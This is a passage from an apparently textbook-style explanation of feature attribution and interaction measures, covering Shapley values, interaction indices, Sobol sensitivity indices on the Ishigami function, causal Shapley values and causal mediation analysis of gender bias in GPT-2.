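| Isolation score | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Removal effect | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Shapley value | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 5 |

The total effect is 5. The isolation scores exclude the joint effect, the removal effects include it three times, and the Shapley values include it once. The book's Shapley value is below 4, the halfway point between its isolation score and its removal effect, because the book gets only a third of the joint effect.

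### Scores for pairs and larger groups

A single number per feature can't show which features interact. The simplest fix is to report every Möbius term, but n features have 2^n − 1 of them. Interaction indices shorten the list by reporting values only for groups of up to k features, and these values incorporate the terms of larger groups.

The Shapley interaction index of a group S is

sum of m(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1) over all groups T that contain S

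It treats S as one player and divides each larger term equally between S and the remaining members of T. For a single feature, it equals the Shapley value. The Shapley-Taylor index leaves the terms of groups smaller than k as they are. For groups of exactly k features it takes

sum of m(T) / C(|T|, k) over all groups T that contain S

where C(|T|, k) is the number of groups of size k inside T. Every larger term is thus divided equally among the groups of size k within it.

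In the study room, with k = 2, the desk, lamp and book form three pairs. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 2/2 = 1, and the Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 2/3. The Shapley-Taylor scores add up to the total effect of 5, with 3 from the book and 2/3 from each of the three pairs. The Shapley interaction scores do not add up to the total effect, because the same joint effect also appears in the scores of the single objects.

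Because "not bad" has only two words, both indices give the pair its full interaction of 5. They differ on the single words. The Shapley-Taylor index with k = 2 gives −0.5 and −3 for the words, which add up to 1.5 with the pair's 5. The Shapley interaction index gives 2 and −0.5, which add up to 6.5 with the pair's 5. Reading these last three values as a breakdown of the score would count the interaction twice.

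### Why one run has two names

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld treat the whole input as the cause and each word as a mediator. Switching the input from corrupted to clean changes the words, and the input affects the score only through them. The run that keeps only "not" leaves the cause at its corrupted value and sets one mediator to its clean value. This is Pearl's Y(0, M(1)), so the isolation score is a pure indirect effect. By the same reasoning, the removal effect is a total indirect effect.

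One can also treat the word "not" as the cause. A reviewer who has just written "not" will probably choose a different next word from one who hasn't, so the other words may mediate its effect on the score. The run that keeps only "not" switches the cause on and holds the mediators at the values they had before it was switched on. The resulting score is Y(1, M(0)), and the isolation score is the natural direct effect of "not".

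The effect is −0.5 whether it is called direct or indirect, because the run is the same. The total effect, however, depends on what is treated as the cause. If the cause is the whole input, the total effect is 1.5, and two runs of the model are enough to measure it. If the cause is "not", the total effect also depends on what reviewers write after "not". It is 1.5 if they always write "bad", and the score of "not good" if they always write "good". Running the sentiment model can't show which word reviewers write. Two papers that choose different causes can therefore report the same −0.5, one as a direct effect and the other as an indirect effect, so a reader has to check what each took the cause to be.

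### Interactions in a sentiment model and in a prompt

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld measured isolation scores and pairwise interactions in BERT-large, a 24-layer language model that others had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. For 100 review sentences, they treated the vector at each token position as a feature, one layer at a time. In a sentence with "not" and "bad", both words had negative isolation scores and their interaction was strongly positive, as in the invented example. In "The wild thornberrys movie is a jolly surprise", the words "jolly" and "surprise" each had positive scores but their interaction was negative. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld call this saturation, because either word pushes the model towards "positive" and the second then adds less than it would alone.

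Across the 100 sentences, interactions made up a larger share of the effects in the lower layers. Their share fell from layer 12 onwards and reached zero in the last layer, while the share of the isolation scores rose. It had to reach zero because the classifier's only input is the vector of one special token, so no other position in the last layer can affect the answer or interact with that token. The gradual decline before that is more informative. It suggests that the model combines words in earlier layers and collects the result in fewer and fewer positions.

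For a second experiment they used a chain-of-thought prompt, which shows a model a worked example with its reasoning before asking a new question. The task was to join the last letters of the two words in a name. The worked example used "Bill Gates", with three sentences of reasoning followed by the answer "ls". They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with every combination of the three sentences and counted a response as correct if the right letters appeared in it. These are the averages over the 77 names, out of 100, on which the model failed without any of the sentences:

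| Sentence in the prompt | Isolation score | Removal effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last letter of "Bill" is "l". | 1.000 | 0 | 0.407 |
| The last letter of "Gates" is "s". | 0.987 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Concatenating them is "ls". | 0.571 | 0 | 0.193 |

The sentence about "Bill" was enough by itself for all 77 names, yet removing it from the full prompt caused no loss, because the other sentences made up for its absence. The interaction between every pair of sentences was therefore negative, and for the first two sentences it was −0.987.

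Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld call the removal effects entirely uninformative here, which seems too harsh. Someone who wants a shorter prompt can correctly conclude from the three zeros that any one of the sentences can be removed. The zeros are misleading only if that person concludes that all three can be removed together.

The same analysis of the phrases within the first sentence gave isolation scores of 0.605 for "The last letter", 0.855 for "of 'Bill'" and 1.000 for "is 'l'". The paper suggests that the prompt may work by emphasising key phrases rather than by guiding the model through the steps. An equally plausible explanation is that a fragment of reasoning may be enough to make the model write out its own steps. The scoring can't distinguish between these explanations because it only checked whether the right letters appeared somewhere in the response. The result also comes from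 one prompt for one task, on a model that is now old.

### How fourteen methods divide an interaction

An attribution method gives each input variable a score for its contribution to the output. Some methods mask variables, as in the examples so far. Others use the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when a variable changes slightly, or pass scores backwards through the network layer by layer. Deng and colleagues examined how fourteen such methods handle interactions.

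Deng and colleagues expanded the output as a Taylor series around a baseline, which serves as the corrupted input. Terms with a single variable are that variable's independent effect, and terms with several variables are interactions. The sum of all Taylor terms that involve exactly the variables in a group is that group's Möbius term. They then proved that each method's score is a weighted sum of these effects, so the methods differ only in their weights.

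| What a variable gets from an interaction it takes part in | Methods |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Gradient×Input, Grad-CAM, LRP-ε |
| All of it | Occlusion-1, Prediction Difference |
| All of it, and so does every other pixel in its patch | Occlusion-patch |
| An equal share | Shapley value, DeepSHAP |
| A share in proportion to the variable's power in the Taylor term | Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale |
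| A share that depends on which members push the output up or down | DeepLIFT RevealCancel |
| A share, but some interactions also go to variables outside them | LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor |

Occlusion-1 is the removal effect, and Prediction Difference averages it over several baselines. The isolation score is not among the fourteen.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For the term x₁²x₂x₃², it gives the three variables 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, whereas the Shapley value gives each a third. Since x₁² equals x₁ at 0 and 1, only switching variables on or off can't reveal the difference between them, but Integrated Gradients also uses the points in between.

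Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should explain almost all of the output, give variables no share of effects they are not involved in, and allocate each effect exactly once. Six methods meet all three conditions: the two that share effects equally, the three that share them by power, and DeepLIFT RevealCancel. Occlusion-1 fails because it allocates each interaction once per member, so it counts the 5 points in "not bad" twice. The isolation score would also fail because it leaves those points out.

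These conditions suit someone who wants to divide the output into shares. A removal effect is meant to predict what happens if a feature is removed, and there is no reason for such predictions to add up to a total. Deng and colleagues themselves say that meeting the conditions doesn't make a method ideal.

They checked the formulas for seven of the methods on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Scores predicted using only first- and second-order terms differed from the actual ones by at most 2.7%. The Taylor argument applies only to smooth networks, which excludes many real ones. The Möbius formulas for the removal effect and the Shapley value don't require derivatives, so they hold for any model.

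### The number of runs

Isolation scores for n features take n + 1 runs of the model, one with everything corrupted and one for each feature. Removal effects take the same number of runs, starting from the clean input. Exact Shapley values depend on all 2^n combinations of clean and corrupted features.

| Features | Isolation scores, or removal effects | Interactions of all pairs | Exact Shapley values |
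|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,051 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for computing exact Shapley values at about 20 features. Beyond that, researchers estimate them. One method adds the features one by one in many random orders and averages how much each one changes the output. KernelSHAP instead fits a model with one coefficient per feature to the outputs for randomly masked inputs. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds coefficients for groups of features to this fit, which makes the estimated Shapley values more accurate.

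### Should the members of a group share equally?

Shapley proved that his value is the only one with these four properties: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each. The proof starts with a game whose output is 1 if all members of a group are present and 0 otherwise. Features outside the group never change the output, so they get zero. The members are interchangeable, since the output is 0 if any one of them is absent, so each gets an equal share of the 1. Every game is a weighted sum of such games, with the Möbius terms as weights, so by the fourth property each Möbius term is divided equally among the features in its group, which fixes all the scores.

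This argument is good if we know only the results of the on-and-off runs and need one number per feature, with the numbers adding up to the output. In "not bad", we also know that "not" reverses the meaning of the word after it, so one could fairly credit "not" with the whole 5 points. Equal sharing gives half of those points to "bad" because it is the word being reversed.

Shapley values can also be the same for models that work differently. Suppose a second model simply adds 2 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad". Its Shapley values are the same as in the example, but deleting "not" would lower its score by 2 instead of 4.5, and "bad" alone would score −0.5 instead of −3. The isolation score and the removal effect, which each measure the result of an actual intervention, would distinguish the two models.

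The shares also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁x₂ at the point where both variables are 1. If the baseline is 0 for both, each variable gets half the credit, and Integrated Gradients gives the same split. If x₁ is already 1 in the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₂. Neither result is wrong, because each measures the change from a different baseline. The isolation score and the removal effect depend on the baseline too, so this is no reason to prefer them to the shares.

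These choices matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. When there are few enough features, reporting the isolation scores and the interactions separately is safer, because the other measures can be calculated from the full set of these terms, but the terms can't be recovered from the Shapley values.

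### Finding interactions among hundreds of inputs

A prompt for a language model can contain hundreds of words, too many to test every combination. In 2025 and 2026, researchers made the search for interactions feasible by assuming that only a few matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately gave both "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX attributed the effect to the pair.

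SPEX replaces Möbius terms with Fourier terms. A Möbius term contributes only if all members of its group are present, whereas a Fourier term always contributes, with a sign that depends on whether the number of masked members is odd or even. Every run therefore carries information about every term, and small errors in the outputs don't grow when SPEX calculates the terms. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, like those used to recover messages from noisy channels, to choose which words to mask. It then decodes the outputs to find the few groups with large terms.

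SPEX handles about 1,000 inputs. In one test with 128 sentences from Wikipedia articles, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. They asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, and the model wrongly chose "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that a four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This is consistent with the model giving the answer to the classic puzzle because the prompt resembled it, but one prompt can't establish that.

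With 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this roughly tenfold. When a group of features has a large Fourier term, the groups made by removing one feature from it usually do too. On 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of these smaller groups also had terms among the largest. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains trees to predict the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. Butler and colleagues also applied it to attention heads, whose interactions a later section covers.

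The nesting may be partly a product of the Fourier representation. If three words have an effect only when all three are present, the Möbius representation has a single term, but the Fourier representation has terms of equal size for every subset of the three. Large Fourier terms for smaller groups therefore don't show that those groups have any effect by themselves. This doesn't harm the search, but it matters to anyone who reads the terms as an account of how the model works. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that the trees do badly when interactions are few and not nested.

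*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also uses trees but calculates Shapley interactions and related indices directly from them. It can then estimate what the trees missed and add a correction. On 54 datasets, ProxySHAP generally had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an extension of KernelSHAP. The correction mostly helps with fewer than 30 features, since its random error grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the groups. For language models, researchers can check the estimates against exact values only up to 25 features, because exact values require testing every combination of features. ProxySHAP also runs on more than 1,000 features, but the accuracy tests at that size used models whose exact values are easier to calculate.

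Interactions can also change with details of the prompt that shouldn't matter. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, gave 50 open language models multiple-choice questions and made small changes to the template around them, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". They calculated the interactions between the words of the question and the options using every combination of those words, which restricts the method to short questions. When the model's answer changed, about half of the important interactions changed sign. In the examples they plot where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important interactions still changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

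In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Some of this instability may come from how Möbius terms are calculated. A four-word term adds and subtracts 16 outputs, so if each output shifts by an independent random amount, the term typically shifts by four times as much, compared with twice as much for a pair. Kang and colleagues said they avoided Möbius terms in the search because of this amplification.

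Interactions among small groups of words seem more dependable. Qin and colleagues found that interactions between few words were the most stable, and that interactions were more stable in larger models and in models with instruction training. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) compared models from several families, including Qwen and Llama, and found that the interactions they shared mostly involved only a few tokens.

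## Sensitivity analysis compared: a three-input test function and inputs that cause one another

Engineers, ecologists and economists also need to know which inputs of a model matter, and they call the methods for finding out sensitivity analysis. The term covers three practices. A local analysis takes the derivative, the rate at which the output changes when one input moves slightly away from a chosen point. A one-at-a-time analysis changes one input by a larger amount and leaves the others at their base values. A global, variance-based analysis varies all inputs over their whole ranges and works out how much of the variation in the output comes from each. (In mediation studies the term also has an unrelated meaning, which is checking how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to overturn a result.)

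One-at-a-time analysis is the closest of the three to the tests in the previous sections. It gives isolation scores if the base values come from the corrupted input, and removal effects if they come from the clean input.

Specialists often try out their methods on a function that Ishigami and Homma published in 1990:

y = sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁

The three inputs are independent, and each is uniform between −π and π.

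### What a derivative misses

Moving x₂ alone from 0 to π/2 raises the output by 7. Yet a local analysis at the point where all three inputs are zero would suggest that only x₁ matters, because the derivatives with respect to x₁, x₂ and x₃ there are 1, 0 and 0. The derivative with respect to x₂ is zero because sin² x₂ has its minimum at zero, where the curve is flat. As *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) points out, a derivative near zero doesn't show whether the point is a minimum or an inflection point, where the curve flattens briefly and then continues in the same direction.

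Changing one input at a time finds the effect of x₂ but can miss that of x₃. From the zero point, moving x₃ any distance has no effect because sin x₁ is zero. If x₁ is π/2 instead, moving x₃ from 0 to π raises the output by 9.7. According to *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020), the method's advantage is that any change in the output must come from the one input that moved. However, the measured effect holds only for the chosen base point.

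Neural networks have many flat regions, because their outputs saturate. Suppose a classifier gives the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is 8 for the clean input and −2 for the corrupted one. The probability falls by 0.88, from 0.9997 to 0.12. The derivative at the clean input is only 0.0003, and multiplying it by the change of 10 in z predicts a fall of 0.003. Gradient-based shortcuts for activation patching, which are tested in a later section, can fail in this way. Derivatives can also overestimate an effect. In the Ishigami function, the derivative of the output with respect to x₁ is 1 at zero, yet moving x₁ alone from 0 to π leaves the output unchanged.

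Many published sensitivity analyses change one input at a time even though their models may be nonlinear, which makes this method risky. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) found that, of 78 papers in environmental science, 22 changed one input at a time and 31 did a global analysis, though only 6 had a clearly linear model. Of 18 papers in economics and finance, 8 changed one input at a time and 5 did a global analysis, while 16 had nonlinear models.

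### Dividing the variance

The standard global measures are the Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur (2022), in *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R*, define the two that analysts use most:

first-order index of xᵢ = Var(E[Y | xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

total index of xᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

E[Y | xᵢ] is the average output when xᵢ has a given value and the other inputs vary. The first-order index is therefore the share of the output's variance we would expect to disappear if we learned xᵢ. The total index is the share we would expect to remain if we learned all the other inputs.

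For the Ishigami function, both can be worked out by hand.

- Given x₁, the average of x₃⁴ is π⁴/5, or about 19.48, and the average of 7 sin² x₂ is 3.5. The average output is therefore 2.948 sin x₁ + 3.5. Since sin x₁ has a variance of ½, this average has a variance of 2.948² × ½ = 4.35.
- Given x₂, the terms with sin x₁ average to zero, which leaves 7 sin² x₂. Its variance is 49/8 = 6.125.
- Given x₃, the average output is 3.5 whatever the value of x₃, again because sin x₁ averages to zero. The variance is 0.
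- The only part left over is 0.1 (x₃⁴ − 19.48) sin x₁, an interaction between x₁ and x₃. The variance of x₃⁴ is 16π⁸/225, or about 675, so this part has a variance of 0.01 × 675 × ½ = 3.37.

These variances add up to 13.84, which matches the closed formula in *The Ishigami function*, a page in the documentation of the OpenTURNS software library. Dividing each variance by 13.84 gives the first-order indices and an interaction share of 0.24. Adding this share to the first-order indices of x₁ and x₃ gives their total indices.

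| Input | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| x₂ | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Sum | 0.76 | 1 | 1.24 |

The Shapley effect is a Shapley value in which the "output" of a group of inputs is the share of the variance that the group explains, so x₁ and x₃ each get half of the variance due to their interaction. pyfirst's *ShapleySobolKNN* estimated the effects of x₁, x₂ and x₃ as 0.43, 0.44 and 0.13 from 10,000 random points.

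The two Sobol indices suit different decisions. A researcher who can measure only one input precisely should choose x₂, which has the highest first-order index. One who wants to simplify the model by fixing an input should look at the total indices. Fixing x₃ would be a mistake even though its first-order index is zero, because the best approximation that ignores x₃ still leaves about a quarter of the output's variance unexplained.

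The zero also depends on the range of x₁. If x₁ varied only between 0 and π, sin x₁ would always be positive, and the first-order index of x₃ would rise to 0.26. A product gives an input a first-order index of zero only if the other factor averages zero, which is easy to overlook. Mohammadi and colleagues list the exact first-order indices of x₂ and x₃ as zero for a function that includes x₂x₃, with inputs between 0 and 1. Their software estimated 0.018, which is correct.

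### Squared effects and signed effects

The first-order index counts only the input's own term and corresponds to the isolation score, while the total index counts every term that involves the input and corresponds to the removal effect. Huang and Joseph (2024) prove in *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* that the total index is the loss in R², the share of variance explained, when the best possible predictor cannot use the input. The first-order index is the R² of the best predictor that uses only that input.

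Variances can't be negative, so with independent inputs a Shapley effect always lies between the first-order and the total index. Shapley values for a single prediction aren't guaranteed to lie between the corresponding scores, because their interaction terms can have either sign. In "not bad", the word "bad" had an isolation score of −3 and a removal effect of +2, and a variance index would not have shown that the signs differ.

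The same thing happens to x₃ in the Ishigami function if we compare two inputs. Let the clean input be (π/2, 0, π), with an output of 10.74, and the corrupted input be (−π/2, 0, 0), with an output of −1. Giving only x₃ its clean value lowers the output from −1 to −10.74, an isolation score of −9.74. Corrupting only x₃ lowers the output from 10.74 to 1, a removal effect of +9.74. The first-order index is still zero because it averages over all values of x₁, and x₃ raises the output when sin x₁ is positive and lowers it by the same amount when sin x₁ is negative.

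The standard method of estimating Sobol indices, which Mohammadi and colleagues call pick-freeze, shows how the measures are related. The analyst draws two random inputs, copies the value of xᵢ from one into the other, and records how much the output changes. Half the average square of this change, divided by the variance of the output, is the total index. The hybrid run is the same as in activation patching, so the total index is an average of squared removal effects over random pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. It is also an average of squared isolation scores, since either member of a random pair could serve as the clean one. To get the first-order index, the analyst averages the isolation scores over the corrupted inputs before squaring, which lets positive and negative effects cancel. The first-order index is therefore not analogous to the isolation score for an input like x₃, whose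 effect changes sign.

Signed effects between two named inputs are more useful for a question about one output. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) defines such effects within sensitivity analysis. Its main effect is the isolation score, and its total effect is the removal effect. Its example is an insurer's pricing model, in which the features that matter most for one policyholder's premium can differ from those that matter most across the portfolio.

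Sobol indices can still help explain a single output if the analyst chooses the range of variation around it. In *Look at the Variance!* (2021), Fel, Cadène and colleagues divided an image into regions and faded random combinations of them towards a baseline. The variance of the classifier's score then showed which regions mattered alone and which mattered only in combination. In a photograph of a lynx, the tips of the ears mattered only if an eye was visible. The method takes N(d + 2) runs for d regions and N samples, or 3,936 runs for 121 regions and 32 samples. The indices have no sign, so they can't show whether a region raises or lowers the score.

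### When one input causes another

The Ishigami example assumed independent inputs, but in real data one input often affects another. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, describe a model that predicts bike rentals from the season, x₁, and the temperature, x₂, which depends on the season. Suppose the trained model ignores the season and computes βx₂. Changing the season while holding the temperature fixed then does not change the prediction, so any one-at-a-time test gives the season a score of zero. In the world, however, winter reduces rentals by making the days colder. In Pearl's terms, the season has a natural direct effect of zero, and its whole effect is indirect.

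Measures that follow the correlation between inputs do give credit to the season, but they can't show why it deserves any. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, worked out the indices for a model that outputs one of two correlated inputs and ignores the other. With a correlation of 0.8, their formulas give:

| Measure | Input the model ignores | Input the model reads |
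|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.64 | 1 |
| Shapley effect | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Total index | 0 | 0.36 |

The first-order index is now larger than the total index, which can't happen with independent inputs. Knowing the ignored input removes 64% of the variance because it is strongly correlated with the input the model reads. The input the model reads has a total index of only 0.36 because, once the ignored input is known, less variance is left to explain. Similarly, removing one of two redundant attention heads has little effect, although that redundancy is in the model rather than the data.

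The Shapley effect can fall outside the range between the two Sobol indices. Iooss and Prieur show this for x₁ + x₂x₃ when x₁ and x₃ are correlated. If all three inputs have a variance of 1, the Shapley effect of x₃ exceeds both of its Sobol indices for correlations between about 0.65 and 0.77.

All these numbers would be the same if the temperature caused the season. Correlations don't show which input causes the other, so an analyst who wants to assign credit by cause has to specify the causal order.

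### Direct and indirect parts of a Shapley value

Heskes and colleagues do this by changing how a Shapley value treats features that haven't been added yet. The earlier examples gave each such feature a single corrupted value, but here the prediction is averaged over a distribution of values. Marginal Shapley values always use the overall distribution in the data. Conditional Shapley values use the distribution among cases that share the added features' values. Causal Shapley values use the distribution that would result from intervening to set the added features to their values.

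An invented example shows the difference. The average temperature over the year is 15 °C, and the model adds 100 rentals for each extra degree. Two days are both 13 °C, so the model predicts 200 rentals below average for each. One is in October, when 17 °C is normal, and the other is in December, when 6 °C is normal.

If we set the season first for the December day, the expected temperature falls to 6 °C, which lowers the prediction by 900. Setting the temperature to 13 °C then raises the prediction by 700. If we set the temperature first, the prediction falls by 200, and setting the season then doesn't change the prediction because the model doesn't use it. Averaging over the two orders gives −450 for the season and +250 for the temperature.

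| Measure | October: season | October: temperature | December: season | December: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Causal Shapley value | +100 | −300 | −450 | +250 |
| Causal, with causes always first | +200 | −400 | −900 | +700 |

Every row adds up to −200 for each day. The marginal values explain both days in the same way, though 13 °C is cold for this October and warm for this December.

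Heskes and colleagues separate direct from indirect effects by splitting each step in two. They first give the feature its value in the model's input while the features later in the order keep their old distribution. The resulting change is the direct part. They then let those later features respond to the intervention, and the further change is the indirect part. Averaging each part over all orders gives a direct and an indirect Shapley value. In the example, the season's −450 is entirely indirect and the temperature's +250 is entirely direct. The split follows the pattern of Robins and Greenland's sum of a pure direct and a total indirect effect, so the indirect part includes any interaction between a feature and the features it affects.

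Heskes and colleagues compared four causal structures that produce the same correlation between x₁ and x₂. In each, the model uses only x₂. The table shows how much of the correlated effect each method attributes to x₁.

| Method | x₁ causes x₂ | x₂ causes x₁ | A third factor causes both | Each affects the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | none | none | none | none |
| Conditional | half | half | half | half |
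| Causal | half | none | none | half |
| Causal, with causes first | all | none | none | half |

Their example for the second column is a model that predicts hotel occupancy from the season, x₂, and ignores the temperature, x₁. Changing the temperature wouldn't change the season, so the temperature should get no credit. For the last two columns, they use obesity and sleep apnoea, which may share a genetic cause or may make each other worse.

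Heskes and colleagues also tested the method on two years of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They trained a model made of many decision trees on the date, the season and four weather variables, and specified only that the date and season could affect the weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based mostly on temperature. Values that always put causes first gave most of the credit to the season, and causal values divided it between season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues argue that dividing the credit matches how people explain events. They didn't test this on people, but they call for user studies.

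Putting causes first also has a technical weakness. For a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, each input has a Shapley value of ¼ when the output is 1. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from x₁ to x₂, the values jump to 0 and ½.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object to both versions. When causal Shapley values add the temperature before the season, they credit the temperature with something the season caused. When the season always comes first, any direct effect it has can't get credit for interacting with the temperature. Sun and colleagues instead give credit to arrows rather than features, much as Pearl's path-specific effects do, so the season's direct arrow can take part in interactions separately from its arrow to the temperature. They report that theirs is the only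 method with all four properties they consider essential, though this partly reflects their choice of properties. Their method requires a complete causal graph without cycles, whereas Heskes and colleagues need only a partial order.

### Explaining the model or the world

The main objection to causal Shapley values is that they include causal effects between features in the world, when the aim is to explain the model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the true features of a case from the numbers that someone enters into an algorithm. The season affects the real temperature, but typing a different season into the bike model doesn't change the temperature in the next field. Intervening on one entry leaves the others with their usual distribution, so marginal Shapley values are the correct causal measure for the algorithm.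 Heskes and colleagues accept this reasoning but choose not to separate features from entries, because separating them hides root causes such as genetic markers.

Janzing and colleagues consider a model that outputs the first of its two binary inputs, on data where the two inputs are always equal. When both are 1, the prediction is ½ above average. Conditional Shapley values give each input ¼, although the second has no effect on the model's output. Marginal Shapley values give the first input ½ and the second 0, which is clearly better for an engineer looking for errors in the model.

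They also ran experiments with linear models, in which marginal values came closer to the true contributions. This is weak evidence for their position because they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is what a marginal Shapley value equals in a linear model. The experiments therefore show how accurate the estimates were, and a supporter of causal values would reject that definition of true contribution.

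In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither marginal nor conditional values are better in general. They found that one worked better for credit scoring and the other for biological discovery. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an example where the choice depends on the purpose. If a model reads body mass index but not weight, conditional values still give weight some credit. This can reveal a dependency in the data, but it would mislead someone debugging the model.

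Marginal values test the model on combinations that never occur, such as a January date with a temperature of 30 °C, where its behaviour may be arbitrary. As a compromise, *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) replaces only the feature of interest and preserves its relation to a chosen set of other variables. One could shuffle temperatures among all days, then only among days in the same season, and compare how much accuracy the model loses. A smaller loss in the second case would indicate that temperature was useful partly because it carried information about the season. A feature the model doesn't use always scores zero, so the method shows the season's indirect contribution without implying that the model uses the season directly.

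The methods' names add to the confusion. Others came to call marginal values "interventional" because of an argument by Janzing and colleagues, but the causal values of Heskes and colleagues also rely on interventions. Sarpong and Commey cite a count of at least four different Shapley values for explaining models and recommend that every paper state which one it computes.

Janzing and colleagues' argument seems right for the words of a prompt. Replacing one word leaves the others unchanged, and the writer's reasons for choosing them are not facts about the model. But the argument doesn't extend to features inside a network, where one feature does cause another. An early attention head that affects the answer only through a later head is in the same position as the season. The causal link between the two heads is part of the model, so an explanation of the model has to include it.

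## Gender bias in GPT-2: neurons and attention heads as mediators

GPT-2 is much more likely to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" than with "he". Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used Pearl's direct and indirect effects to find which neurons and attention heads carry this preference. They had presented a shorter version at the NeurIPS conference as *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. Zhao and Hastie had applied mediation analysis to machine learning a year earlier, but only to simple models, and they didn't measure natural effects. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), which applies the method to grammar, credits Vig and colleagues with introducing it to language models.

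### From "nurse" to "man"

The outcome Y is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 small gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so Y is 0.14. The treatment replaces "nurse" with "man". Now "he" gets 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, and Y is 13.1. Because Y varies a lot from sentence to sentence, Vig and colleagues divide each effect by the starting value:

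total effect = Y(man) / Y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

The total effect measures how strongly the subject of the sentence changes the model's choice of pronoun, and part of that is ordinary English rather than bias. An unbiased model would give both pronouns equal chances after "nurse", so Y would be 1, but it should still prefer "he" after "man". If Y were still 13.1 after "man", the total effect would be 12.1. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the conference paper (2020), one reviewer complained that the paper neither defined bias nor linked the treatment effect to it.

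### Which runs the effects need

Vig and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one number in the vector that represents a word after a given layer, not a number inside an MLP. They intervene only at the position of the profession word. In the notation of the drug example, X is 0 for "nurse" and 1 for "man", and M is the neuron's value.

| Prompt | Neuron's value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "The nurse said that" | its own | Y(0) |
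| "The man said that" | its own | Y(1) |
| "The nurse said that" | copied from the "man" run | Y(0, M(1)) |
| "The man said that" | copied from the "nurse" run | Y(1, M(0)) |

After each copy, the later layers compute as usual from the altered state. The effects are then

natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) / Y(0) − 1

natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) / Y(0) − 1

For example, if copying one neuron's value into the "nurse" run raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, its indirect effect would be 0.5, which is the neuron's isolation score divided by the starting ratio. The first two runs can be reused for every neuron, so each additional neuron requires two more runs.

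To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse, and "was screaming" fits the injured farmer. Y is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring", and the treatment changes "she" to "he".

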